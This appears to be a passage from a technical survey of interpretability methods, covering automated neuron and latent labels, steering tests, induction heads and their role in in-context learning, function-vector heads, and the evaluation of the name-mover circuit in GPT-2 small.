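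*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond purely by chance.

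Méloux and colleagues produced a similar result with a BERT model whose weights were all random. They ran it on 300 film reviews and averaged each review's activations over its tokens. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages were significantly correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. The likely explanation is that the activations still depended on which words were in the review, and the probe, rather than the model, learned which of those words go with praise.

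When researchers search through tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance, as in the salmon study. For each of a range of concepts, Korznikov and colleagues picked the single latent that best separated examples with the concept from those without it. A probe on that latent averaged 0.70 accuracy, compared with 0.50 for guessing, both for a normal autoencoder and for one with random latent directions.

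Méloux and colleagues propose comparing each result with the same analysis of randomised copies of the network. In their tests, this removed some false findings and made the remaining effects much smaller. They call passing this comparison a very low bar. The analysis may detect a property more strongly in the trained network than in its random copies even if the trained network never uses that property. Researchers therefore still have to intervene, for example by removing the decodable information and measuring how the model's behaviour changes.

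### How well labels predict effects

Huang and colleagues tested whether labels based on what activates a neuron also predict its effect on the model's output. They used tasks such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They patched in the activations of chosen neurons from a prompt about another country and counted how often the model gave that country's capital. On most tasks, choosing neurons by GPT-4's labels changed the answer about as often as choosing them at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. The team found no task in which patching a single neuron could change the answer this way.

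Choosing neurons by how closely their activation tracked the relevant words worked far better than choosing them by their labels. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the words most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. Activation data therefore helped to find neurons with an effect, but GPT-4 seems to have lost much of that information by summarising a few top-activating passages in a phrase.

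*Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the label scores of latents with their success in steering, across 90 sparse autoencoders for three models. A language model judged whether the steered text included the concept in the latent's label, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The rank correlation between label scores and steering scores was 0.30, which means that the autoencoder with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was highest, at 0.54, for the sparsest autoencoders. It disappeared when the team steered only with the latents that most changed the model's next-token predictions. These figures compare averages for whole autoencoders, so they don't show whether latents with better labels steer better than others in the same autoencoder.

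*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) looked at individual latents that predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. If such a latent helps cause the mistakes, steering with it more strongly should have a larger effect. The effect on the answers grew steadily with steering strength in 51.8% of the cases tested, compared with 46.6% for random active latents.

In a study of hallucination in Gemma 2 2B, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found one latent that is active on names the model can recall facts about and another that is active on names it can't. Steering with the second, "unknown entity" latent made the model decline to answer questions. This suggested that the model uses the latent to determine when to say it doesn't know.

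In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026), Vicentino looked for such a latent in Qwen3.6-27B, a larger open model. Given one known and one unknown name, the best latent would rank them correctly 81% of the time. An ordinary probe managed 89%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Steering with the latent did not make the model better at judging when to decline. Ablating 200 latents together had a large effect, four to eight standard deviations beyond that of ablating random sets of 200, which confirmed that these latents mattered. Vicentino then had Claude check the answers and found that the ablation had made the model invent more, although the effect had at first looked like a control on hallucination. On names the model supposedly knew, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct ones had fallen from 8% to zero.

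Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, went back to the original latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The earlier steering had added a vector about twice as long as the residual stream itself, far more than the latent adds on ordinary text. Che and Li instead paired a question about a known name with a similar one about an unknown name, and gave the latent in the first question the value it had in the second. They then calculated

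installation = (rate of declining with the value copied in − normal rate for known names) / (normal rate for unknown names − normal rate for known names)

A result of 1 would mean that the latent's normal values account for the whole difference between known and unknown names. The result was a small fraction of that, and the model declined more often only when the latent went beyond its natural range. The test can detect an effect where there is one, because a separate direction for refusing instructions changed behaviour at natural values. A set of 147 latents for matching verbs to their subjects also did well, at least with one of two ways of setting their values.

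Che and Li caution that a weak result does not rule out other causal roles for the latent. For example, it might be one of several components that all have to change before the model declines to answer. The evidence so far supports "unknown entity" well as a description of what activates the latent, but it does not support a name like "hallucination control".

### Labels made from effects

One response is to base the label on how the unit affects the output. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this. The first, which takes less compute, multiplies the unit's output vector by the matrix that converts the residual stream into logits, and lists the tokens whose logits rise or fall the most. The second sets the unit to a high value on a few prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change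 the most. A language model then turns either list into a label.

In one example, a unit is active mainly on sentences about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Either description alone would be misleading, but together they suggest that the unit helps the model produce phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war".

The team tested whether each label described what activates the unit (its trigger) and how the unit changes the model's output (its effect). To test the trigger, a language model wrote sentences that should activate the unit and neutral ones that should not, and the team compared the activations. To test the effect, the team steered the model with the unit and with two random ones, and a judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Labels from top passages usually did better on the trigger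 test, and labels from outputs did better on the effect test, often by a wide margin. Labels that combined both sources generally did best on both. In a sample of 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests, the trigger and effect descriptions were similar for 41% and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one description generalised the other or added something to it.

Labels based on a latent's effects also helped find inputs that activate latents researchers had called "dead" because no text in their dataset activated them. Prompts built from the output labels and tokens activated 62% of a sample of these latents in the residual stream and 9% of those in MLP blocks. But most of the successful prompts were just a start marker and a single token, so they don't show that the latents matter in ordinary text.

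Output labels also have limitations. The method that needs less compute misses any effect that passes through later layers, and both methods describe effects only in terms of tokens, which may not suit a unit that tracks, for example, position in a sentence. The judge's test measures only sufficiency, not necessity.

Better evidence about the trigger may narrow the gap as well. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They treated each latent as a classifier that predicts a tag when the latent is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. The match between latent and tag was

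F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + w·FP + FN)

where TP is the number of posts with the tag that the latent picks out, FN the number it misses, and FP the number it picks out that lack the tag. The weight w depends on how common the tag is. With the authors' settings, if 1% of posts have the tag, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as a miss. This favours latents that are rarely active without their topic. For each forum, the authors dropped tags with few posts and latents with little sign of an effect on the output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

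Steering with these latents usually produced text on the labelled topic. On several forums it worked about as well as a light form of fine-tuning, though less well than asking the model to mention the topic. Removing the filter that selected latents for their effects on the output made only a modest difference. So for the selected latents, evidence about what activated them was alone a good guide to their effect.

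The result applies only to carefully chosen latents. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 latents, and the method kept at most 50 per forum. The chosen latents steered better than random ones even with their old labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of automated labels. So part of the improvement came from choosing better latents rather than describing them better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, so the experiment doesn't show what the latents do at their natural values.

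How well a latent's activity indicates its function probably also depends on the kind of label. Text about baseball tends to continue with more about baseball, so a latent that is active on the topic can help the model's predictions by promoting the same topic. We have less reason to expect activity and function to match for a label like "deception", because a latent could be active on stories about liars without playing any part when the model itself lies.

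## Induction heads: evidence from scores, training and ablation

"Induction head" is probably the most thoroughly tested label for an attention head, and people use it to make two claims. The first is that the head completes repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dursley" appears in a text and "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Dursley" more likely. The second is that these heads are the main cause of in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of the prompt to predict better or do a new task. This second claim is much broader and needs different evidence.

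### The mechanism

Suppose a text contains the tokens [A][B] and later [A] again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict [B]:

1. At [B], a previous-token head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before, which is [A], and adds information about it to the residual stream. The stream at [B] now carries a mark meaning "the token before this one was A".
2. At the second [A], the QK part of the induction head compares the current token with the marks at earlier positions. The mark at [B] matches, so the head attends to [B].
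3. The OV part of the induction head copies the identity of [B] and raises its logit.

These steps work for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in training. They need at least two layers, because a head in a one-layer model can compare the current token with the token at an earlier position, but not with the token just before that position. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the weights of a two-layer model without MLP blocks.

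Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the second [A] to the first [A] and copies the first [A]'s position. The induction head then attends to the next position, which holds [B]. Two induction heads may therefore work in different ways, because the name describes what a head does.

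### Scores for finding induction heads

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on random tokens, and they measure that behaviour with two scores. For the prefix-matching score, they repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times. The score is the average attention that each token gives to the tokens that came right after its earlier copies. For a sequence that appears only twice, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use

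prefix-matching score = Σᵢ a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁) / total attention from the second copy

where rᵢ is the i-th token of the first copy, r′ᵢ is the same token in the second copy, and a is the attention weight from one to the other. A score of 1 would mean that the head always attends exactly where an induction head should.

The copying score is based on the head's direct effect on the logits. It measures how much of the increase goes to the token the head attends to, compared with the other tokens in the sequence, and runs from −1 to 1. This score tests the operation and the direct effect in the label, while prefix matching tests the trigger.

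In ordinary text, a head might attend to "Dursley" after "Mrs" just because surnames often follow "Mrs". Using random tokens rules out this simpler explanation, because the only reason to expect a particular token is that it followed the current token earlier in the sequence.

Some later studies used only the prefix-matching score. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, left out the copying score because many heads that are not induction heads also copy. They call the heads they selected "behavioural induction heads" and note that a true induction head must be verified mechanistically. Their reason is a good one for not relying on copying alone, but prefix matching alone can also mislead. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads with high prefix-matching scores and negative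 copying scores, which means they attend to the right token but make the model less likely to predict it.

A stricter test measures how much of a head's effect the label explains. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes replacing the attention weights in two-layer models with idealised ones. Ablating a head raises the model's loss, the standard measure of prediction error, and Scherlis's team measured how much of that increase the idealised head avoided. A head that always attended to the previous token avoided 99% of it. An induction head that attended only to exact matches and to the first token of the text avoided about 65%, and letting it match two preceding tokens added another 10%. Even the extended description therefore leaves about a quarter of the induction head's contribution in these models unexplained.

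### The six arguments of 2022

To study in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. If the model uses the earlier text well, its loss should be lower at the 500th token. They analysed 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters at different points in training and gave six arguments that induction heads account for most of this improvement. They also graded each argument for three groups of models:

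| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
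| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The mechanism should help with in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones in these measurements | – | – | Analogy |
| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

A dash means they gave no grade. They rated the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, as strong and causal for both groups of small models and as medium for large models.

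The ablations covered more than 50,000 combinations of head and training snapshot. In small models without MLP blocks, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. The result is easiest to interpret in these models because only the heads can use earlier text, and the only other contribution to the logits depends on the current token alone. In a model with MLP blocks, ablating a head can also disrupt neurons that depend on its usual output, and an MLP block that combines information from two heads might still work fairly well with one. Olsson and colleagues therefore call their evidence for models with MLP blocks only suggestive. They did not run ablations on their large models, partly because of the compute required.

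Ablating most of the other heads increased in-context learning as measured by loss, even though it damaged the model. This is probably because earlier text improves predictions more when a model is worse at ordinary prediction. The measure can therefore change even when the model's ability to use context does not.

For large models, the most striking evidence comes from examples in the 13-billion-parameter model. One head attended from each word of a German sentence to the counterpart of the next word in the English and French versions. A second head worked on lines like "July lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. From the colon, this head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. Both heads also passed the random-token test, although the translation head had a copying score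 of only 0.20. These cases make it plausible that induction heads do more than literal copying, but the team picked the examples by hand and did not measure how much the heads contribute to in-context learning overall.

### What the timing can and cannot show

In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved suddenly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, early in training. The difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

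The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from induction heads. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "The Dursleys" when the phrase had appeared earlier. They became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An unrelated improvement in the use of context would probably not have produced this mistake.

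The timing is unlikely to have matched by chance in so many models. But as Olsson and colleagues point out, both changes could have a common cause. For example, the model may have just learned to pass information from heads in one layer to heads in the next, which would allow both induction heads and other mechanisms that use context to form. The timing is also less precise in the large models, for which the team had only 14 or 15 snapshots. And since the loss at token 50 keeps falling after the window, the model must keep learning new ways to hold the loss at token 500 lower by the same amount. Induction heads could therefore account for most in-context learning when it first appears and for much less of it by the end of training.

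To go beyond correlation, the team changed the architecture. A key is the vector at a position that a head's QK part compares with the current token. In the modified models, each head used a mixture of two keys,

new key at j = s · (key at j) + (1 − s) · (key at j − 1)

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. The mixture contains information about the previous token, so a single layer can now form an induction head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This makes coincidence very unlikely, and it is some evidence that training builds these heads because they reduce prediction errors. It does not fully exclude a common cause, since the new keys would help any mechanism that needs to know the previous token.

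### Redundant heads

Ablating heads one at a time can be misleading, even in a small model. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained a two-layer model without MLP blocks on a simple matching task. Each prompt showed two images of handwritten characters with random labels, then repeated one of the characters, and the model had to give its label. It reached 99.99% accuracy.

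All eight heads in the second layer behaved at least somewhat like induction heads. Ablating the strongest one lowered accuracy to about 98%, and ablating any other single head made almost no difference. When Singh and colleagues kept the strongest head and ablated the other seven, accuracy was also about 98%. The strongest head was therefore close to sufficient for the task but hardly necessary, since the other seven together could nearly do it without that head. A researcher who ablated only one head at a time might conclude that no single head mattered much.

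The team also trained the model with only one second-layer head active from the start. The model learned the task whichever head they chose, but more slowly. The extra heads seem to speed up learning even though the finished model doesn't need them all. This was a tiny model with a single task, but researchers should ablate similar heads together and also test each head alone in other models too.

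### Ablation in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova ablated heads in two much larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They mean-ablated the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and, as a control, random heads from the same layers. They measured few-shot learning, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples of a task and the model has to solve a new example.

In one task, the label was "Foo" if a sequence of four letters alternated, as in Q A Q A, and "Bar" if the letters were random. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B was right 91.3% of the time. Ablating the top 1% of heads reduced this to 59.7%, while ablating random heads reduced it only to 85.9%. Guessing would score 50%, so necessity corrected for guessing is (85.9 − 59.7) / (91.3 − 50) = 0.63, which is high for about ten of the model's 1,024 heads. The effect was smaller in InternLM2-20B, where accuracy fell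 from 88.1% to 73.4%.

The pattern mostly held on ordinary language tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over a prompt with none. When Llama-3-8B had to judge whether sentences were subjective, ablating the top 1% of heads removed 63.8% of this benefit, compared with 11.8% for random heads. When the task was detecting hate speech, however, ablating the induction heads had no more effect than ablating random ones.

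The team then kept the heads but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. This reduced Llama's accuracy in the letter task to 65.3%, so most of the damage from ablation came from losing this attention pattern. This is better evidence for the label than ablation alone because it links the effect to the pattern that the label describes.

### Function-vector heads as a rival explanation

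A different kind of head, called a function-vector head, could explain some of these results. These heads produce a function vector, which represents the task shown by the examples in a prompt, such as capitalising a word. When researchers add this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without useful examples, the model often does the task anyway.

To find them, Yin and Steinhardt first averaged each head's output over prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and patched in the average for one head at a time:

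function-vector score = score of the right answer with the average patched in − its score without the patch

A head scores highly if its usual output is enough to make the model favour the right answer despite the bad examples.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads on each score. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But in most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove heads that help through function vectors.

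When the team ablated heads chosen by induction score alone, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, ablating induction heads did about as much damage as ablating random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. In the reverse test, accuracy still fell substantially when they ablated function-vector heads and spared the top 2% of induction heads. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the difference between their effects grew with model size.

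The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because the team chose them for their effect on few-shot tasks but chose induction heads for where they attend in random text. To limit this advantage, the team tested on tasks not used to select the heads. If a head does both jobs, leaving it out of the ablation also hides whatever its induction behaviour contributes. The experiment therefore shows that larger models can do these tasks without heads that only do induction, but it doesn't rule out a contribution from induction in heads that do both.

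Much of the disagreement with the 2022 results comes from different definitions of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. On this measure, ablating induction heads did more damage than ablating function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. So induction heads can help predict later tokens in ordinary text even if they contribute little to few-shot tasks.

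Yin and Steinhardt's disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova is harder to settle, because both studies measured few-shot accuracy. Crosbie and Shutova did not separate out function-vector heads, so those heads could have caused part of the effect they found. Their attention-blocking results do not rule this out. In the letter tasks, blocking mainly stopped heads from attending to labels and punctuation in the examples, and function-vector heads also tend to attend to the end of each example. The disagreement could also come from the choice of tasks, since detecting alternating letters may depend more on induction than Yin and Steinhardt's language tasks do.

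The same study shows how timing can mislead. In Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only at around step 16,000. A researcher going by when accuracy first rose would have credited induction heads, but ablation in the finished models pointed to function-vector heads. Many heads with high final function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, and the team saw no change in the other direction, so induction may be a step towards function vectors. These changes also mean that a head's label can be right at one point in training and wrong later.

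### Symbolic induction heads

Some researchers also use the word "induction" for heads that work with more abstract patterns. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B continues sequences that follow the rule ABA or ABB in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Each prompt had two complete examples made of random tokens and a third with its last token missing. The model completed 95% of the prompts correctly.

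To find heads that carry the rule and not a particular word, Yang and colleagues patched activations between two prompts with the same answer. For example, one prompt follows ABA and ends with "cup tree", and the other follows ABB and ends with "tree cup", so the answer to both is "cup". Copying an activation from the ABB prompt to the ABA prompt would change nothing if the activation contained only the word "cup", but would change the answer to "tree" if it represented "repeat the second item". They call the heads that had this second effect at the last position symbolic induction heads. Ablating the heads with the strongest effects quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. When they ablated the weakest heads in the same layers as a control, they had to remove nearly all of the model's heads to get the same drop.

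Symbolic induction heads in Llama3-70B are mostly distinct from ordinary induction heads. Across the model's heads, the symbolic induction score correlated at only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, but at 0.82 with a measure of how much each head contributes to function vectors. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that induction heads might also match abstract patterns, and their examples show that some do. On the ABA task, however, a largely separate set of heads does this in Llama3-70B. The name "symbolic induction head" is therefore not evidence that ordinary induction heads drive abstract reasoning.

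### Higher scores and greater reliance

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested whether training that raises induction scores also makes ablating induction heads more harmful, as it should if high scores show how much a model relies on those heads. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on natural text only and others on the same kind of text mixed with short sequences of random tokens that immediately repeated. Models of the same size used the same amount of training compute.

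In the two smaller sizes, high induction scores appeared two or three layers earlier in the network when the training text included the repeated sequences. But the models did not become consistently better at few-shot tasks. Sabry and Belz then ablated the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, or as many random heads, and measured the change in few-shot accuracy relative to the intact model:

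| Model and training text | Induction heads ablated | Random heads ablated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B, natural only | −22.6% | +17.0% | −39.6 |
| 0.13B, with repeats | −4.9% | +7.3% | −12.2 |
| 0.5B, natural only | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.4 |
| 0.5B, with repeats | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.1 |
| 1B, natural only | −19.5% | −4.0% | −15.5 |
| 1B, with repeats | −14.5% | −2.6% | −11.9 |

Sabry and Belz conclude that models trained only on natural text rely more on their induction heads. The drops in the first column fit this at every size, but subtracting the effect of ablating random heads reverses the order at 0.5 billion parameters. At 1 billion, the model trained on natural text had both the higher early peaks in induction score and the larger drop, so higher scores went with greater reliance. The clearest mismatch between scores and reliance is in the smallest model, where removing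 random heads improved accuracy by 17%, which suggests a lot of noise. The study is good evidence that raising the scores need not improve few-shot learning, but weaker evidence about how reliance changes. It also gives some support for a role for induction heads, because ablating them did more damage than ablating random heads in all six rows, although the ablations did not exclude function-vector heads.

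### Evidence that induction heads are essential

The strongest recent result in favour of induction heads comes from Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*. They arranged eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated these four blocks in a random sequence. The same token could have a different successor in each block, so the model had to work out which block it was in, because simply copying whatever had followed the token before would often give the wrong answer.

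The team ablated all the induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models. Accuracy fell to chance in the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it dropped sharply but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had little effect. In the model of Singh and colleagues, the remaining induction heads had compensated for ablated ones, but here the team removed all of them together, so none were left to compensate.

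During the prompt, some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to tokens that had followed the current one in the right kind of block. They depended on earlier heads that carry information about preceding tokens. When the team ablated one of these earlier heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to tokens that had followed the current one, but it could mostly no longer pick out those from the right block. The same kind of induction head also helped with ordinary sentences. In a text that mentioned both San Antonio and San Francisco, it attended more to "Antonio" when the context favored San Antonio. Induction heads can therefore do more than follow the simple [A][B] rule. But every sequence in the ablation test consisted of repeated patterns, so the result provides little evidence about tasks like translation or judging sentiment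 from examples.

### A verdict on the two claims

The claim that induction heads complete repeated patterns is well supported by evidence from attention on random tokens, weights in small models and ablation in larger ones, and researchers have found such heads in many models. The label best fits heads that score high on both prefix matching and copying. It should not imply that a head only completes patterns. In GPT-2 small, for example, Wang and colleagues found that induction heads serve another function in the circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John.

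Induction heads drive in-context learning in small models without MLP blocks, if in-context learning means predicting later tokens better than earlier ones. The claim that they drive it in general is too broad. In larger models, they clearly help when the prompt contains patterns to repeat or match. For few-shot language tasks, the best-controlled comparison suggests that function-vector heads matter more, but some heads do both jobs, so it is hard to say how much induction still contributes.

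## Name-mover heads: evidence from causal paths and weights

Researchers usually find induction heads by searching for a known attention pattern. Wang and colleagues found name-mover heads by starting from a behaviour, identifying the heads that produced it, and then working out what those heads did. The behaviour was completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

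A simple algorithm solves the task:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the remaining name (Mary).

Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out this algorithm. Some attend from the second "John" to the first, or to the token after it, and mark the name as repeated. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") pass this information to the end of the sentence. Name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

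### Finding the heads that write the answer

If patching a head changes the answer, the head may write to the output itself, or it may only influence a later head that does. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate the two cases. It measures the effect of one head on a chosen target, which can be the logits or the input of a later head:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and save the activations from both.
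2. Run the original sentence again, but give the head its activation from the three-name version and hold every other head at its original value. The MLP blocks recompute as usual. Save what now arrives at the target.
3. Run the original sentence once more, change only the target's input to the saved value, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

With the logits as the target, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero), 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, which means these two normally work against the right answer.

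This step tests necessity only for a head's direct effect on the output. Path patching holds the other heads fixed, so their outputs cannot change in response. Some of those outputs later turned out to change when the heads were not held fixed.

### What the heads do with a name

The three helpful heads could have raised the logit of "Mary" in many ways, so the next steps tested whether they copy the name. At the end of the sentence, the heads gave the right name an average attention of 0.59, which supports the trigger in the label. Across 500 sentences, the team then found a correlation above 0.81 between how strongly each head attended to a name and how far its output pointed towards that name's logit, as one would expect if the heads copy whatever they attend to. Neither measurement tests any of the four criteria, because both describe what the heads do on this task and not how much it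 matters.

The most direct evidence of copying comes from the weights. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP block, multiplied it by a head's OV matrix, and converted the result into logits. This simulates a head that gives all its attention to the name. The copy score is the share of cases in which that name is among the five highest of about 50,000 logits. All three name-mover heads scored above 95%, while an average head scored less than 20%.

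The copy score tests what operation a head performs, which activation patching alone cannot identify. It is also some evidence that the head does the same thing in other sentences, because the calculation depends very little on the rest of the sentence. But the team calculated it only for names, and a head that copies any word would score just as well. When they ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens, most of the name movers and related heads also affected the logit of the correct next token. The evidence that these heads move something is therefore stronger than the evidence that they specialise in names.

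### How the heads choose a name

A head that copies names must also attend to the right name. Wang and colleagues repeated path patching with the name movers' queries as the target and found that four heads, the S-inhibition heads, had a large effect. When they patched all four, the name movers attended more to "John" and less to "Mary".

These heads could have been passing on the name "John" itself or its position in the sentence. To find out, the team patched in their outputs from sentences with different names, different name orders, or both. The results roughly fitted

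logit difference ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

where P is 1 if the information about position is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the information about the name itself is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it concerns the other name in the sentence. With both kinds of information reversed, the model preferred "John" by 3.16. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

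### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for the full set of 26 heads. Let F(C) be the average logit difference when all heads outside the circuit C are mean-ablated. Let M be the full model, and let C \ K be the circuit without the heads in a set K.

- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, so that the circuit performs like the model.
- Completeness requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so that the circuit and the model also respond alike to damage.
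- Minimality requires that for each head v in the circuit, there is some set K for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large, so that no head is superfluous.

Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient, but the test had no random circuit for comparison. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's, so it achieved 87% of the model's performance. The team left all MLP blocks running in this test. When they removed every MLP block after the first from the full model, it preferred the wrong name. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only together with MLP blocks that the explanation doesn't cover.

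Completeness tests whether an explanation omits redundant components. Suppose a model has two identical circuits for a task and needs only one. An explanation that contains one of them is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that circuit from both the explanation and the model, the explanation has nothing left, while the model still does the task using the other circuit.

There are about 67 million subsets of 26 heads, so the team could test only a sample. Removing random subsets, or whole groups such as the name movers, produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model. The team then searched for bad cases by repeatedly adding whichever head widened the gap most to the set being removed. They found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference. One set contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and the team could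 not explain why removing it affected the circuit and the model so differently.

A simpler circuit that lacked the negative heads and some spare heads had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. Tests on random subsets readily showed that it was incomplete, though the two circuits did about equally badly on the hardest sets. A researcher who judged by faithfulness alone would have chosen the less complete explanation.

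All 26 heads passed the minimality test, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference. Two heads passed because removing either one lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41. Head 9.6, a name mover, passed even though removing it raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11 when the other two name movers had already been removed. The test ignores the sign of the change, so this increase counts as a contribution. Other heads probably took over and contributed slightly more than 9.6 had.

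*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compared the circuit's choices with the model's, sentence by sentence. Under mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit usually gave the right answer where the model did not. The team then restored omitted heads at 63 head-position pairs. On new sentences, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points.

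In the errors the team traced in detail, the restored heads changed how much the name movers attended to each name. This is compatible with the label "name mover", because a head that copies names will copy the wrong one if it attends to the wrong one. But it means the published circuit leaves out part of what determines the choice of name.

### How the ablation method changes the score

The 87% also depends on how the team measured it. Miller and colleagues calculated the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers,

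recovery = 100% × logit difference with only the circuit / logit difference of the full model

and varied the method. One choice is between removing nodes and removing edges. Removing a node changes a head's output for every later component, whereas removing an edge changes it only for one particular later component. The circuit is a claim about which heads influence which others, so removing edges fits the claim better. Wang and colleagues had removed nodes. When Miller and colleagues removed edges at the token positions given in the original explanation, the median recovery was well over 100%. The circuit then favours the right name more strongly than the model does, so some of what it leaves out must work against the right name.

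Other choices also affected recovery. It was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and lower when the team ablated heads at every token position. It rose with the number of sentences used to calculate the averages for mean ablation, and was higher for sentences in which the repeated name came first. Recovery also depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average first and then divide, recovery is 89%. If we divide first and then average, it is 138%, because the circuit recovers 200% on the sentence where the model's logit difference is only 0.5. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, which gives the lower figure. Recovery on individual sentences varied widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

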